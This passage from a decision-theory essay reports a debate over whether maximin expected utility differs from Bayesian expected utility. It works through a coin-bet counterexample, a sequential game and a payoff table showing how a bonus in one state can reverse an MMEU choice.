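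### Expected utility under another name?

The same debate turned to whether a well-behaved alternative to expected utility is really an alternative. The critic argued that a worst-case agent either behaves like a Bayesian or wastes utility. He relied on theorems like the one by Abraham Wald that Pettigrew and colleagues used against MMEU. He thought these theorems clearly favoured expected utility, and he knew of no comparable theorems favouring another rule.

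The defender replied that this shows only that some prior fits the agent's behaviour, not which prior the agent should use. The defender added that an agent could reach the same strategy by judging decision rules on their merits and applying the best one to its set. The critic thought this left only a difference in psychology.

They then tested the claim on particular rules. The defender suggested that maximin amounts to maximising expected utility under the most pessimistic prior. The critic objected that the worst prior differs between options, and imagined a menu with one option that is acceptable under every prior and many others that are each excellent under one prior and disastrous under the rest. Maximin picks the acceptable option, although it is not the best under any of those priors. The defender answered that the set of priors should also include their mixtures, and that the agent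 may randomise. The minimax theorem then implies that maximin's choice from any one menu is the best under some prior in the set. The critic accepted this for single choices but not for preferences in general.

His counterexample works with Soares's coin. The bets on heads and tails each have a worst case of −6 cents, while a binding toss of a fair coin to choose between them is worth 5 cents under every prior. Suppose each bet, but not the toss, gains a 1-cent bonus. The MMEU agent still prefers the toss to either improved bet, since their worst cases are −5 cents. No Bayesian can share this preference, because the two improved bets average 6 cents under every prior, so at least one of them must be worth more than the toss.

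The critic added that a game could reveal the difference. Suppose a fair draw decides whether the agent chooses between the toss and the improved bet on heads, or between the toss and the improved bet on tails. An agent that applies MMEU afresh after the draw takes the toss either way and expects 5 cents. An agent that applies MMEU to whole plans takes whichever improved bet is offered, because that plan has an expected value of 6 cents under every prior. In this game, the stable version of MMEU makes the same choices as a Bayesian who thinks the coin is fair.

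So the critic is right about any single problem of this kind. But the prior that stable MMEU appears to use still changes with the payoffs from one problem to another. We can return to the Game of Drawers, with utility equal to dollars, and add $10 to both drawers of Box 1.

| | Drawer A, expected | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1, with bonus | +$13 | +$12 |
| Box 2 | +$5 | +$10 |
| Worst expected value | +$5 | +$10 |

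The agent originally chose A, as if it were certain of facing Box 1, but now chooses B, as if it were certain of facing Box 2. Under MMEU, as under maximin, giving every option the same bonus in one state can reverse an agent's choice. The same change never reverses a Bayesian's choice.

A defender of MMEU can say that the bonus makes Box 1 the lucky box, so the agent should now worry about Box 2. This gives a reason to care about the worst case, but it doesn't help someone who thinks utilities already include everything worth caring about. A better set of probabilities can make such reversals rarer. For example, if the probability of Box 1 lies between 40% and 60%, the agent opens drawer B with or without the bonus. But for any set that leaves some probability uncertain, one can construct a choice that a bonus of this kind reverses.
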